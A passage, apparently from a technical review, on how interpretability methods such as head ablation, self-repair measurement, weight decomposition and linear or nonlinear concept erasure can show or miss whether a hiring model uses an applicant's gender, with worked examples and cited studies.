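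Removing many heads at once avoids the search but can hide a different arrangement, in which the heads' effects cancel. If A lowers the woman's margin by 1 and B raises it by 1, removing both leaves the margin unchanged, but removing only one changes it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) counts both components as important in such a case, even though the model can do without the pair. To rule out both arrangements, an auditor has to test heads separately and in groups.

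### Backup heads

Both heads in the table are always active, whereas a backup head contributes little until another head fails. Researchers found an early example in GPT-2 small, using a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary and the model must supply her name. Heads called name movers attend from the end of the sentence to the earlier "Mary" and copy the name. When researchers removed these heads, other heads contributed more to the correct answer.

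*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of these backup heads directly adds only 0.07 to the gap between the logits of the correct name and the repeated one in the intact model. With the main name movers removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen comparison head stays near zero. An auditor who ranked heads by their contribution in the intact model would probably have dismissed this one.

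However, there was a sign of the backup even in the intact model, where it gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.29. When heads were ranked by this weight, averaged over 96 prompts, a randomly chosen backup would rank above a randomly chosen other head 96% of the time. In the hiring model, an auditor could similarly look for heads that attend to "She" but contribute little to the margin, then remove the heads that contribute most and measure the first group again.

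Some of the repair comes from heads that normally suppress the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the name task to two heads that lower the logits of names they attend to. The name movers' output makes these heads attend more to the correct name. Without the name movers, they attend to it less and so suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it more strongly.

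A hiring model could have the same arrangement. Suppose that head A lowers a woman's margin by 1 logit, and that a later head responds to A's output by raising it by 0.6. Gender then lowers her margin by 0.4 logits overall. Removing A also stops the later head's contribution, so the auditor measures a change of only 0.4. This is the pair's combined effect on the decision, but it understates how much A uses gender.

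Compensation occurs in more than one task, and between whole layers as well as single heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how language models recall facts and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers make the model's most likely token less likely. If these layers do so less strongly when that token has less support, they too could hide part of an ablation's effect.

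*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much of a head's contribution the rest of the model restores. When an ablation removes the head's direct contribution to a logit,

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If the direct contribution falls by 1.0 but the logit falls by only 0.3, the self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. Across a million tokens of ordinary training text, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. The effect also appeared in models of other sizes and families. To avoid measuring noise, self-repair was measured for each head only on the 2% of tokens where that head had its largest direct effect.

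The repair was incomplete, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits. The auditor therefore has reason to record margins as well as decisions, because a backup that restores 90% of a head's effect may keep every Yes and No the same but leave a detectable change in the margin.

Kamath and colleagues ran into a similar problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a sentence about Aunt Sally that resembles the one about Aunt Mary Sue. They picked the heads that contributed most to carrying "Sally" to the end of the text, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on the key side of those heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

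The comparison is consistent with the suspected compensation by later heads, but it doesn't show which heads changed or whether they had been inactive before. An auditor can still use it by running each ablation twice, once normally and once with the other heads' attention frozen. If removing gender from a head changes the margin only when the other heads' attention is frozen, the head uses gender, and the rest of the model can compensate for its removal.

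### Solving a task with almost any attention pattern

A single component can reveal little about a network, both because of redundancy and because networks can divide the same task between attention and the other components in many ways. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a language of nested brackets in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a network has to identify the type of the last unmatched opening bracket.

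Their main theorem concerns a two-layer network. It assumes that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. It also assumes that the network predicts as well as possible on sequences of any length, and that every bracket contributes to the second layer's output.

The proof starts from the fact that a matched pair, such as "()", should have no effect on later predictions. Suppose that the second layer added something nonzero for each matched pair. One could then insert a thousand copies of the pair, and their total would swamp everything else in the sum. Layer normalisation would then shrink the information about the unmatched bracket almost to nothing, and the network would make mistakes. The contributions of the two brackets must therefore cancel. If the opening bracket has score s_open and value v_open, and the closing bracket has s_close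 and v_close, then, once the mean has been subtracted from the values,

exp(s_open) v_open + exp(s_close) v_close = 0

The softmax's denominator is missing because layer normalisation removes the overall scale anyway. Solving for the closing bracket's value gives

v_close = −exp(s_open − s_close) v_open

So if the network attends three times as strongly to the opening bracket, the closing bracket's value has to be three times as long and point the opposite way. If it attends equally to both, the values need equal lengths. The values are fixed, so the gap between the two scores has to be the same whichever closing bracket the network is reading from. If q₁ and q₂ are the vectors for two such brackets, and e_open and e_close those for the matched pair,

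(q₁ − q₂)ᵀ W_QK (e_open − e_close) = 0

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It restricts only differences between scores, so many different attention patterns can meet it. They also proved that, with suitable values and a large enough MLP, patterns that meet the condition can produce perfect predictions. After the matched pairs cancel, only the unmatched opening brackets remain, each in a direction that depends on its type and depth. The MLP can then read off the type of the innermost one.

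Uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, also meets the condition. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with uniform attention can produce this language at any length, and the uniform-attention networks they trained were more than 99% accurate. In such a network, no feature affects where any head attends, so no head's attention depends on bracket type. The network's predictions still depend on bracket type throughout, so an auditor would be wrong to infer from the attention scores that the network ignores it.

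Wen and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training leads to such variety. They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted the last closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. For each design, they trained 40 networks from different random starting values and compared the second-layer attention patterns on a sequence of 16 brackets by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. When they built the first layer to output only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24 in one version, so the near-random variety depends partly on how constrained the rest of the network is.

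The trained networks also differed in how well they handled longer sequences. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy was far from perfect, and it was lower for networks that violated the balance condition more. A training penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy. Similar results on short sequences therefore did not mean that the networks had learned equally good methods.

Another of their theorems concerns individual weight matrices in a large transformer with random weights. Given any one of these matrices and two smaller transformers that do different things, one can, with high probability, delete weights from the large network in two ways, so that one version approximates the first small transformer and the other approximates the second. The chosen matrix is identical in both versions, so nobody could tell from it alone which function the network computes.

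Readable attention can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to copy its input, and it reached more than 96% accuracy. Some heads clearly attended to closing brackets, which had no apparent bearing on copying. The residual connections can carry each token to the output without attention, so these heads may have had little to do with the task.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. The theorems show that certain networks exist, and larger transformers can represent at least as many solutions. But the theorems don't show how often training on ordinary text finds solutions with uninformative attention, and the bracket experiments used small networks with one head per layer. Researchers have also found many heads in language models whose attention matches an understandable function. Wen and colleagues accept that one can still work out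 the mechanism of a particular trained model, and say that their results don't contradict research on circuits. For the hiring model, the results rule out inferring function from attention alone, but an analysis that also follows values and MLPs could still succeed.

They also compare two earlier ways of measuring a head's importance. One disables a head and leaves the others unchanged. The other prunes heads while the rest of the model continues to train, so the remaining heads can adapt. Interpretable heads seemed more important when measured by pruning. Retraining might show that a hiring model can do without gender, but the company uses the model without that retraining, so an audit needs the test that leaves the other heads unchanged.

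### The evidence for attention superposition

With backup heads, each head does something recognisable on its own. Attention superposition would be a harder case for an auditor. In superposition, the model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, and each of those heads takes part in several behaviours. The largest activations of every head might then concern something other than gender, and gender might show up only in weak activations that look like noise.

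A head can also have several functions without superposition. The line-width head that Luger and colleagues examined, for example, also handles years and long words. Later layers can distinguish a head's functions from its output alone because it writes in many directions. They would need other neurons to tell apart two things that a single neuron responds to, since a neuron writes along only one direction. A head with several functions is therefore not evidence that any function is spread over several heads.

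Toy models show attention superposition, but the evidence from language models is less direct. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for it with multi-token transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a whole attention layer. Each dictionary feature f detects something at an earlier position j with strength z_f(j), moves it to position i, and writes it there along direction d_f:

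output at i = Σ_f d_f Σ_j A_f(i, j) z_f(j), with A_f(i, j) = Σ_h ℓ_fh a_h(i, j)

Here a_h is the attention pattern of head h in the original model, and ℓ_fh is a learned number for how much feature f relies on that head. A feature can therefore use several heads at once. In a version trained for comparison, every feature had to use a single head. In an 18-layer model, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked words with no apparent relation.

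Jermyn and colleagues took this as significant evidence of attention superposition, though they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The unrestricted version can always reproduce the single-head version, so it should do at least as well even in a model without superposition. The evidence is therefore the size of the gap and the poorer features. Jermyn and colleagues also found that one dictionary for the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. This would be expected if heads in the two layers copy some of the same information, which is also required for one head to back up the other.

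Luger and colleagues, who work at the same company and include some of the same researchers, were more cautious by May 2026. They suspected that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They also doubted whether the toy models capture something that happens in real heads. They would count a behaviour as an example if it is hard to understand in any single head but becomes clear when one views a few heads together. They would not count heads that each make sense alone, even if those heads combine to do something complex.

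A day later, Braun and colleagues published new evidence from a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits a layer's query and key weights into simple pieces, and one piece can belong to several heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both important on more than 96% of tokens, together directed attention to the previous few tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces hardly changed average attention.

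Braun and colleagues call this strong evidence that attention to previous tokens is distributed across heads. It might not meet the stricter standard of Luger and colleagues, because one of the heads is recognisable on its own as a previous-token head. The heads also seem to divide the work rather than duplicate it, since they mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. Their overlap is about what random matrices would have, or slightly less. If gender lay in the part read by one of these heads, the others might not be able to replace that head.

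An auditor cannot assume that gender is or isn't in attention superposition in the hiring model, so the practical response is to measure gender's total effect over groups of heads, which works in either case.

### Decompositions that cross head boundaries

Several methods replace heads with units that can span them. The simplest is to train a sparse dictionary on the summed output of an attention layer. If 40 heads each write a little gender information along the same direction, the dictionary can show it as one feature, with the total strength that later layers receive. If all the gender features in every attention layer stayed at zero, and the dictionaries' errors were small, the auditor would have evidence about what whole layers write. But such a dictionary doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did, and Jermyn and colleagues point out that its features have no fixed link to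 particular heads.

A multi-token transcoder also shows where the information comes from and which heads carry it. For the hiring model, it might show a feature that picks up gender at "She" and moves it to the final position through six heads. The auditor could then ablate those heads together. But the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so gender could change those patterns without appearing in the transcoder's features. Kamath and colleagues also found that when either method was used at every layer, errors accumulated in the residual stream until error terms dominated the attributions. In that case, the absence of gender from the labelled features would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

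Low-rank sparse attention learns new attention patterns, each shared by a group of features, instead of reusing those of the original heads. It could therefore help with claims about where the model attends as well as what it copies. Luger and colleagues note that all three methods are limited because each learned feature writes along a single direction. A head that copies many properties of a person at once, including gender, becomes many separate features, so an auditor would again have to collect the features related to gender and add them up. The learned attention patterns can also be as hard to interpret as the original ones.

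Braun and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, divide the model's weights instead of its activations. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Ignoring rotary position encoding, each pair of a query piece c and a key piece c′ contributes

(v_c · x_i) (u_c^h · u_c′^h) (v_c′ · x_j)

to the attention score of head h, before scaling. Here v is the direction that a piece reads from the residual stream, and u^h is what it writes inside head h. The reading directions are the same for every head, so an auditor could look for pieces that read gender once per layer and see their effects in all its heads.

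An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant pieces is fully or partly removed, and it searches for the combinations that change the output most. Training would therefore penalise the method for marking heads A and B both as unimportant, because removing both would change the decision. But the method could mark only A as important, because the decision stays the same whenever A remains. The auditor would then learn that the model uses gender but might miss B, so removing A would not fix the model.

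One of the paper's case studies involves gender. After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One route carries the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost" through the values of the last attention layer. The query and key pieces on this route are active on almost every token because they support attention to the previous word in general. Searching the attention scores for gender would probably miss this route, although removing its attention-output piece changes the model's top prediction to "his".

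Braun and colleagues tried to find the smallest set of pieces that would still produce "her". Six were enough, and they raised its probability to 0.895. But when the researchers searched for a damaging way to switch the other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces could not counteract other parts of the model that promoted different words. When the researchers required the set to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 pieces, and the probability could still fall to 0.443.

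The corresponding six pieces for "The prince lost his crown" were less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the sentence about the princess with only these pieces, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun by default unless something contradicts it. If so, this would be another case of a model using a feature's absence.

The method does not yet give strong evidence that a model does not use a feature. Keeping only the pieces marked as important raised the model's average loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training compute. A 20-step search for damaging combinations found some that changed the output moderately, and a 160-step search found some that changed it drastically. Braun and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should have to withstand every such search, so it is unclear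 how many steps an auditor should require.

Their example of closing a bracket shows that a test run only in a reduced model can miss something the full model depends on. After "< u , v", the full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the second attention layer's output at "v" lowers this to 0.015. In a reduced model with only the 158 pieces selected for this prediction, removing the same layer's output pieces leaves the probability near 1. An auditor who tested gender only in such a reduced model could find that it makes no difference, even though the full model depends on it.

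## Testing absence by changing the feature and watching the output

An auditor can avoid the problem with reduced models by running the full hiring model with gender changed and measuring how far the margin moves. The four changes below run from the broadest, rewriting the application, to the narrowest, editing the input to one head. Each tests a different absence claim, and each can show no effect even when the model uses gender.

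| What the auditor changes | Claim it tests | One way a null can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in the text of the application | Decision claim | Effects with opposite signs average to zero |
| Gender in the residual stream, at every layer and position | Route claim | Gender survives in a form that later layers can read |
| Gender in the queries and keys of every head | All-heads claim | Changing both sides of a match leaves the score the same |
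| Gender in the queries and keys of one head | Single-head claim | Other heads compensate, so the margin stays the same |

### Swapping gender in the application

To test the decision claim, the auditor writes a second version of each application that switches the applicant's gender, then compares the two margins. "She led a team of six engineers" becomes "He led a team of six engineers", and the first name and title change too. The auditor needs no access to the model's internals, and the test covers every way gender could affect the margin, including ways nobody has thought of.

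The swap has to change every mention of gender that the claim covers. If a letter contains twelve pronouns and the auditor changes one, the other eleven still identify the applicant as a woman. Some sentences have no clean counterpart. For example, "She was the first woman to captain the club" becomes an odd claim when "man" replaces "woman". *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version of this problem in mathematics, where a single template is unlikely to fit even two problems from a standard collection. Applications are more regular, but the auditor should still report how many letters had no clean swap, because gender may matter most in those letters.

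Averages can also hide an effect, for example if being a woman raises the margin for nursing posts and lowers it equally for engineering posts. The auditor should also compute the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Replacing any word can shift the margin a little, so the auditor should compare this figure with the shift from an edit such as changing "led a team" to "ran a team".

### Erasing gender from the residual stream

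If the auditor also changes "netball" to "rugby" and the margin moves, the swap can't show whether the model inferred gender from netball or gave the sport itself less credit. Erasure can help separate these explanations. The auditor leaves the text unchanged and removes gender from the model's vectors, which in principle keeps the information about the sport.

Amnesic probing, which uses repeated probes and projections, is one way to do this. In BERT, which has 768 dimensions, Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions to erase information about where phrases start, but 738 to erase information about each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on. Removing those 738 lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 7.05%, while removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so most of the damage would have occurred whatever the directions represented.

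Another control gave the erased property back to the model as a label and retrained the next layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.78% for grammatical relations, which suggests the erasure had also removed other information. Both controls guard against wrongly concluding that a model uses a property. An auditor who finds no effect has the opposite concern, that the erasure removed too little.

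*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives an eraser with an exact guarantee. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess if and only if women's vectors and men's vectors have the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because, for a linear classifier with a convex loss such as logistic loss, replacing every vector with its group's mean cannot raise the expected loss. If the two means are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same vector, so a constant guess does just as well.

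With two genders, their eraser has a simple form. Let μ be the mean of all the vectors, δ the women's mean minus the men's, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Then

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

The fraction is a linear estimate of how female the vector looks. The eraser moves each vector along δ by that fraction, which gives both groups the same mean, μ. LEACE changes the vectors less on average than any other linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that achieves this.

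A common shortcut is to subtract each vector's component along δ. This also equalises the means, but the proof in *MidSteer* (2026) that it matches LEACE assumes that the vectors have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real residual streams can be very far from this. Delisle and Tan found models with almost all the variance along one direction. If the auditor subtracts the component along a dictionary's gender direction instead of δ, the means stay unequal. For example, 60% of the difference in means remains when the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

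The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, editing one layer at a time. The older method removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech partly predictable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The largest effect on word prediction came from editing layer 6 with the older method, but layer 11 with LEACE, which had mild effects up to layer 8.

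Erasing gender in one layer is not enough for the route claim, because later layers may make what remains readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit and apply an eraser at the first layer, run the next layer on the edited vectors, fit and apply another there, and continue through the last layer. They used this method to erase part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

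Removing part-of-speech information from Pythia 6.9B raised its loss to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would get from knowing only how common each token is. Losing that information should not make a model worse than one that ignores the context. Some of the damage probably comes from feeding the layers vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

Unnatural vectors can also produce a false null. Suppose g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and an MLP neuron that raises the margin computes max(0, −g), so it is off for women and on for men. Erasure sets g to about 0, a value that no applicant has, and the neuron is off at 0. An auditor who erased gender only from women's applications would therefore see no change from this neuron. Setting g to −1 instead would switch it on.

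### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers only linear readers, and a transformer is not one. Take two coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose women's vectors are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and men's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and no linear classifier can do better than guessing. But two MLP neurons can recover gender exactly from coordinates a and b:

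max(0, a + b − 1) + max(0, −a − b − 1)

This is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. An attention head can also distinguish the two. If its query reads a and its key reads b, a position's score for itself is proportional to ab, which is positive for women and negative for men.

Nonlinear probes recover erased attributes in practice. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested five earlier erasers on gender in biographies and race in social media posts. Even after the best of these, nonlinear probes were 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than chance. The five did not include LEACE, but its guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes either. Their method, which repeatedly reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence, brought the probes close to chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*,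 found that gender and similar attributes became steadily harder to recover as their projection kept fewer dimensions of the vector. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves the rest of the model with less information.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method which guarantees, under ideal conditions, that no reader can recover the erased concept. To erase gender, an encoder compresses each vector, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed version and a gender label. Training penalizes any dependence between the compressed version and gender. If the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, the compressed version contains everything in the original vector except gender. On BERT's vectors for biographies, the accuracy of gender probes fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the profession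 74% of the time, compared with 56–61% for Obliviator.

Training doesn't guarantee those ideal conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender, which fails in an applicant pool where nearly everyone who plays netball is a woman. There is a practical obstacle as well: the later layers of the hiring model can't read the compressed vectors. The auditor can use the decoder instead, and change gender where LEACE would delete it. If e is the encoder and d the decoder, the edit for a woman's vector h is

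h′ = h + d(e(h), man) − d(e(h), woman)

Adding only the difference between two reconstructions keeps the original vector and cancels much of the decoder's error. Simai and colleagues used this kind of edit to make Qwen2.5-7B's output less toxic.

Linear erasure has another gap, which appears whenever gender correlates with something the model legitimately uses. Suppose 80% of the men in the applicant pool and 20% of the women have an engineering degree. Take any linear score computed from the erased vectors, and suppose it treats women and men with the same degree status alike. Let its average be m₁ for people with the degree and m₀ for people without. The men's average then exceeds the women's by

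(0.8 − 0.2)(m₁ − m₀)

Erasure forces this difference to zero, so m₁ = m₀, and the score contains no information about degrees. A score that differs by degree status must therefore differ by gender among people with the same degree status. For example, a score of 1 for a degree plus 0.6 for being a woman averages 0.8 for both men and women. It passes the test for the whole pool, yet gives every woman 0.6 more than a man with the same degree status.

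*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this conflict in general and looks for it in image models. After LEACE, sensitive attributes remained detectable within task groups in all four models tested on photographs of celebrities. On chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes were still detectable after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis. A probe on the erased vectors did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, and that result by itself could look like complete erasure.

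The same effect may explain a result in *LEACE*. After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies, a classifier still identified people's professions correctly at different rates for women and men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, then rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors.

He et al. modify LEACE to equalise the means within each task group. An auditor of the hiring model could similarly erase gender within each type of post and level of qualification, then train linear and nonlinear probes within those groups. The probes need applications not used to fit the eraser, because its guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it. An eraser fitted to the whole pool also removes some of the information about netball and engineering degrees, because they correlate with gender. If the margin still doesn't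 move, the null result also applies to that removed information, unless the effects cancel.

### Changing gender only where heads compute scores

To test the all-heads claim, the auditor edits gender in the vectors that feed the queries and keys, and leaves the inputs to the values and MLP layers alone. With x̃ for an edited vector, a head then computes

s′_ij = x̃_iᵀ W_QK x̃_j / √d_head

but still copies from the original x_j. If any score changes, the all-heads claim is false, at least for the direction that the auditor edited.

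The query and key sides need separate edits, because changing a feature on both can leave the score unchanged even when the head uses it. Suppose a head's score is g_i g_j, where g_i is the applicant's gender at the final position and g_j is the gender of the word at position j, with 1 for female and −1 for male. "She" in a woman's application scores 1 × 1 = 1, and "He" in a man's scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Reversing gender on both sides, or swapping it in the text, leaves the score at 1. Reversing it only on the query side changes the score to −1. The head gives higher scores to words that match the applicant's gender, which would matter in an application that also mentions a manager of the other gender.

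The effect on the margin is a separate question, and the swapped pairs offer a convenient way to measure it. The auditor records every head's attention weights on the man's version, then runs the woman's version with those weights frozen in place. (The two versions need the same number of tokens.) The mixed run shows what her margin would be if gender could no longer affect where any head attends. In this invented case, the auditor tries all four combinations:

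| | Her attention weights | His attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Her text | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| His text | −0.1 | 0.4 |

A plain swap shows no difference between the top left and bottom right cells. The mixed runs show that gender lowers her margin by 0.5 through the attention weights and raises it by 0.5 through what the heads copy and the MLP layers compute. For this pair, the decision claim is therefore true, but the route claim is false.

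Freezing all the attention weights also stops later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, although MLP layers can still respond. The model may behave unusually in the mixed runs because they combine attention weights from one real application with the text of another. Editing only the gender direction is less disruptive if that direction correctly represents gender.

### Changing gender in one head

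The narrowest edit changes gender in the queries and keys of a single head. The auditor can then test the single-head claim directly by watching that head's scores. The margin is much less informative here because backup heads can hide the effect.

Nam and colleagues measured how far a head's importance depends on the other heads. They multiplied the output of each head in four Llama 3 models by a gate between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to help the model predict correct answers, without changing its weights. They trained the gates twice, once with slight pressure toward 1 and once with slight pressure toward 0. If a head's gate stays near 1 even under pressure toward 0, the head supports the task. If the gate moves toward 1 in the first run and toward 0 in the second, the head is irrelevant.

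In ten runs of the procedure for each model and task, only 0.7–1.5% of heads supported the grammar tasks every time, but 68–73% did so at least once. The model was the same in each run, so it must contain several different sets of heads that can perform the task. A head can be essential to one set but irrelevant when another is active. These gates scale a head's whole output rather than one feature, but the same problem would arise if changing gender in a single head had no effect on the model's output.

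### A step that seemed to be missing

Kamath and colleagues reported a negative finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku that shows how far narrow edits can support a claim of absence. Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answers Yes, and it answers No if "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of the first step.

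In the yellow version, the answer traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and in the red version to a feature for discordant statements. Each feature was active only in its own version. Both received strong input from the word "banana", through general noun features and some banana features. These inputs differed somewhat between the two versions, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

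The explanation was that different heads carried the input in each version. What the researchers call concordance heads attended from the colour word to "banana" in the yellow version, and a different group, the discordance heads, did so in the red version. In the attributions, features for the stated colour on the query side paired directly with banana features on the key side. Yellow raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and red did the reverse. The concordance heads then converted the information at "banana" into the feature for a plausible property, while the discordance heads converted it into the feature for a discordant statement.

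To test this account, the researchers took the yellow version and edited only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening one red feature and weakening one yellow feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and even moderate edits changed the answer from Yes to No. Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also flip the answer. Turning No into Yes through the concordance heads took a larger edit than turning Yes into No through the discordance heads. They suggest that several checks may have to succeed for the model to answer Yes, while one clear mismatch is enough for it to answer No.

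The same heads were active when the model was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. A query-side feature for numbers five apart paired with "5" on the key side, or with "6" when the researchers changed the sum. They again saw no clear sign that the model calculated the total first.

The edits are good evidence that these heads help determine the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model skips the colour step. A model that first computed "yellow" and then compared it with the stated colour would also switch to No if the stated colour became red. The evidence against this extra step comes from the attributions, in which the key-side terms were for bananas rather than for a computed colour.

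That evidence depends on the quality of the dictionary. A "banana" feature may already include yellowness, just as a netball feature can include gender, or a computed colour may be in the error terms. The model must also store the fact that bananas are yellow somewhere. According to the researchers, the heads' query-key weights can store it, since they respond to the pairing. The model therefore seems to store the fact without computing the colour as a separate intermediate result.

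A more direct test would remove any trace of yellow at "banana" while leaving the stated colour and the other banana features unchanged. If the answer stayed the same, and other heads had not compensated, the case against the extra step would be stronger. Even then, the finding would apply only to yes-or-no questions of this kind, because the model may well compute the colour when asked what colour a banana is. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary.

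Their finding is still more persuasive than a null result alone, because they identified what the model does instead and changed the answer by intervening on it. An auditor of the hiring model could similarly show which qualifications drive the heads' scores and the margin. This would not rule out the use of gender, since a model can use both gender and qualifications.

### A stress test of claims about heads

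*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) suggests that the usual evidence for what an attention head does is weaker than it looks. An auditor might also rely on such evidence to argue that a head has nothing to do with gender because it helps with dates. The study tested heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

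The study applied four tests:

1. Necessity: switching the head off harms one kind of task more than the others.
2. Decodability: a simple probe can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets.
3. Repair: after the head has been switched off, restoring its original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model do the original computation.

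Switching off the five heads selected for clock times in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt reversed 82% of the drop caused by switching off that head. Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. The rise was larger, 1.338, when the copied output came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

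Quirke reports eight cases in which a head or group of heads passed the first three tests, with the repair coming from the prompt, but none passed the fourth. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Most tests were of selected heads, so an MLP layer or a different group of heads could still perform the computation.

The study also shows that a failed edit is hard to interpret. Quirke found a direction in Qwen that separated addition from subtraction inside longer sums, and added it during generation to switch the operation. The model gave the switched answer in none of 32 trials each way, although for one type of sum the edit had almost no effect of any kind when switching one way. A similar edit, adding a known task direction, raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but did nothing when the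 prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method can therefore detect a state in one setting and may miss one in another, and Quirke does not claim that the state is absent.

For the hiring model, the equivalent test copies a head's output from a woman's application into a man's. The control copies the head's output from another man's application with similar qualifications. If both change the margin by the same amount, gender is probably not the cause. If neither changes it, the head might still use gender in combination with something the copied output lacks. Quirke also cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that an edit can change a model's output through a pathway the model does not normally use. This could make an unused feature look important, or cancel out a real effect so that the test finds none.

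### Why not only swap inputs?

Internal edits can mislead in many ways, so an auditor might prefer to skip the decomposition and swap gender in thousands of applications, which tests the decision claim directly. If the application were a short form with a few fixed options, the auditor could test every version with each gender, and the decomposition would add no evidence about the decision claim.

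Letters and CVs have far too many possible versions to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no properties, such as whether the applicant has a degree or has taken a career break, make 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Swaps show what happens in the combinations the auditor tried, and the weights can suggest which others to try. For example, the input weights of the MLP neuron that penalises women in engineering show that it responds to both "woman" and "engineering". This would give an auditor who had tried only nursing posts a reason to test engineering posts next.

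Weights can also reveal a general habit of a head. If v is an eigenvector of W_QK, meaning that W_QK v = λv for some number λ, then a vector v at both positions contributes

vᵀ W_QK v = λ |v|²

to the score before scaling. A positive λ therefore makes the head attend more where the two positions share that property, and a negative λ makes it attend less. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. This requires no prompts at all, and it fits their observation that the same heads check both bananas and sums.

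If a head in the hiring model had a large positive eigenvalue for a direction close to gender, the auditor could reasonably suspect that the head compares the genders of two people. Swapping the applicant's gender in letters that mention nobody else could not reveal such a comparison. The auditor would need four versions of a letter, one for each combination of a female or male applicant and a female or male manager.

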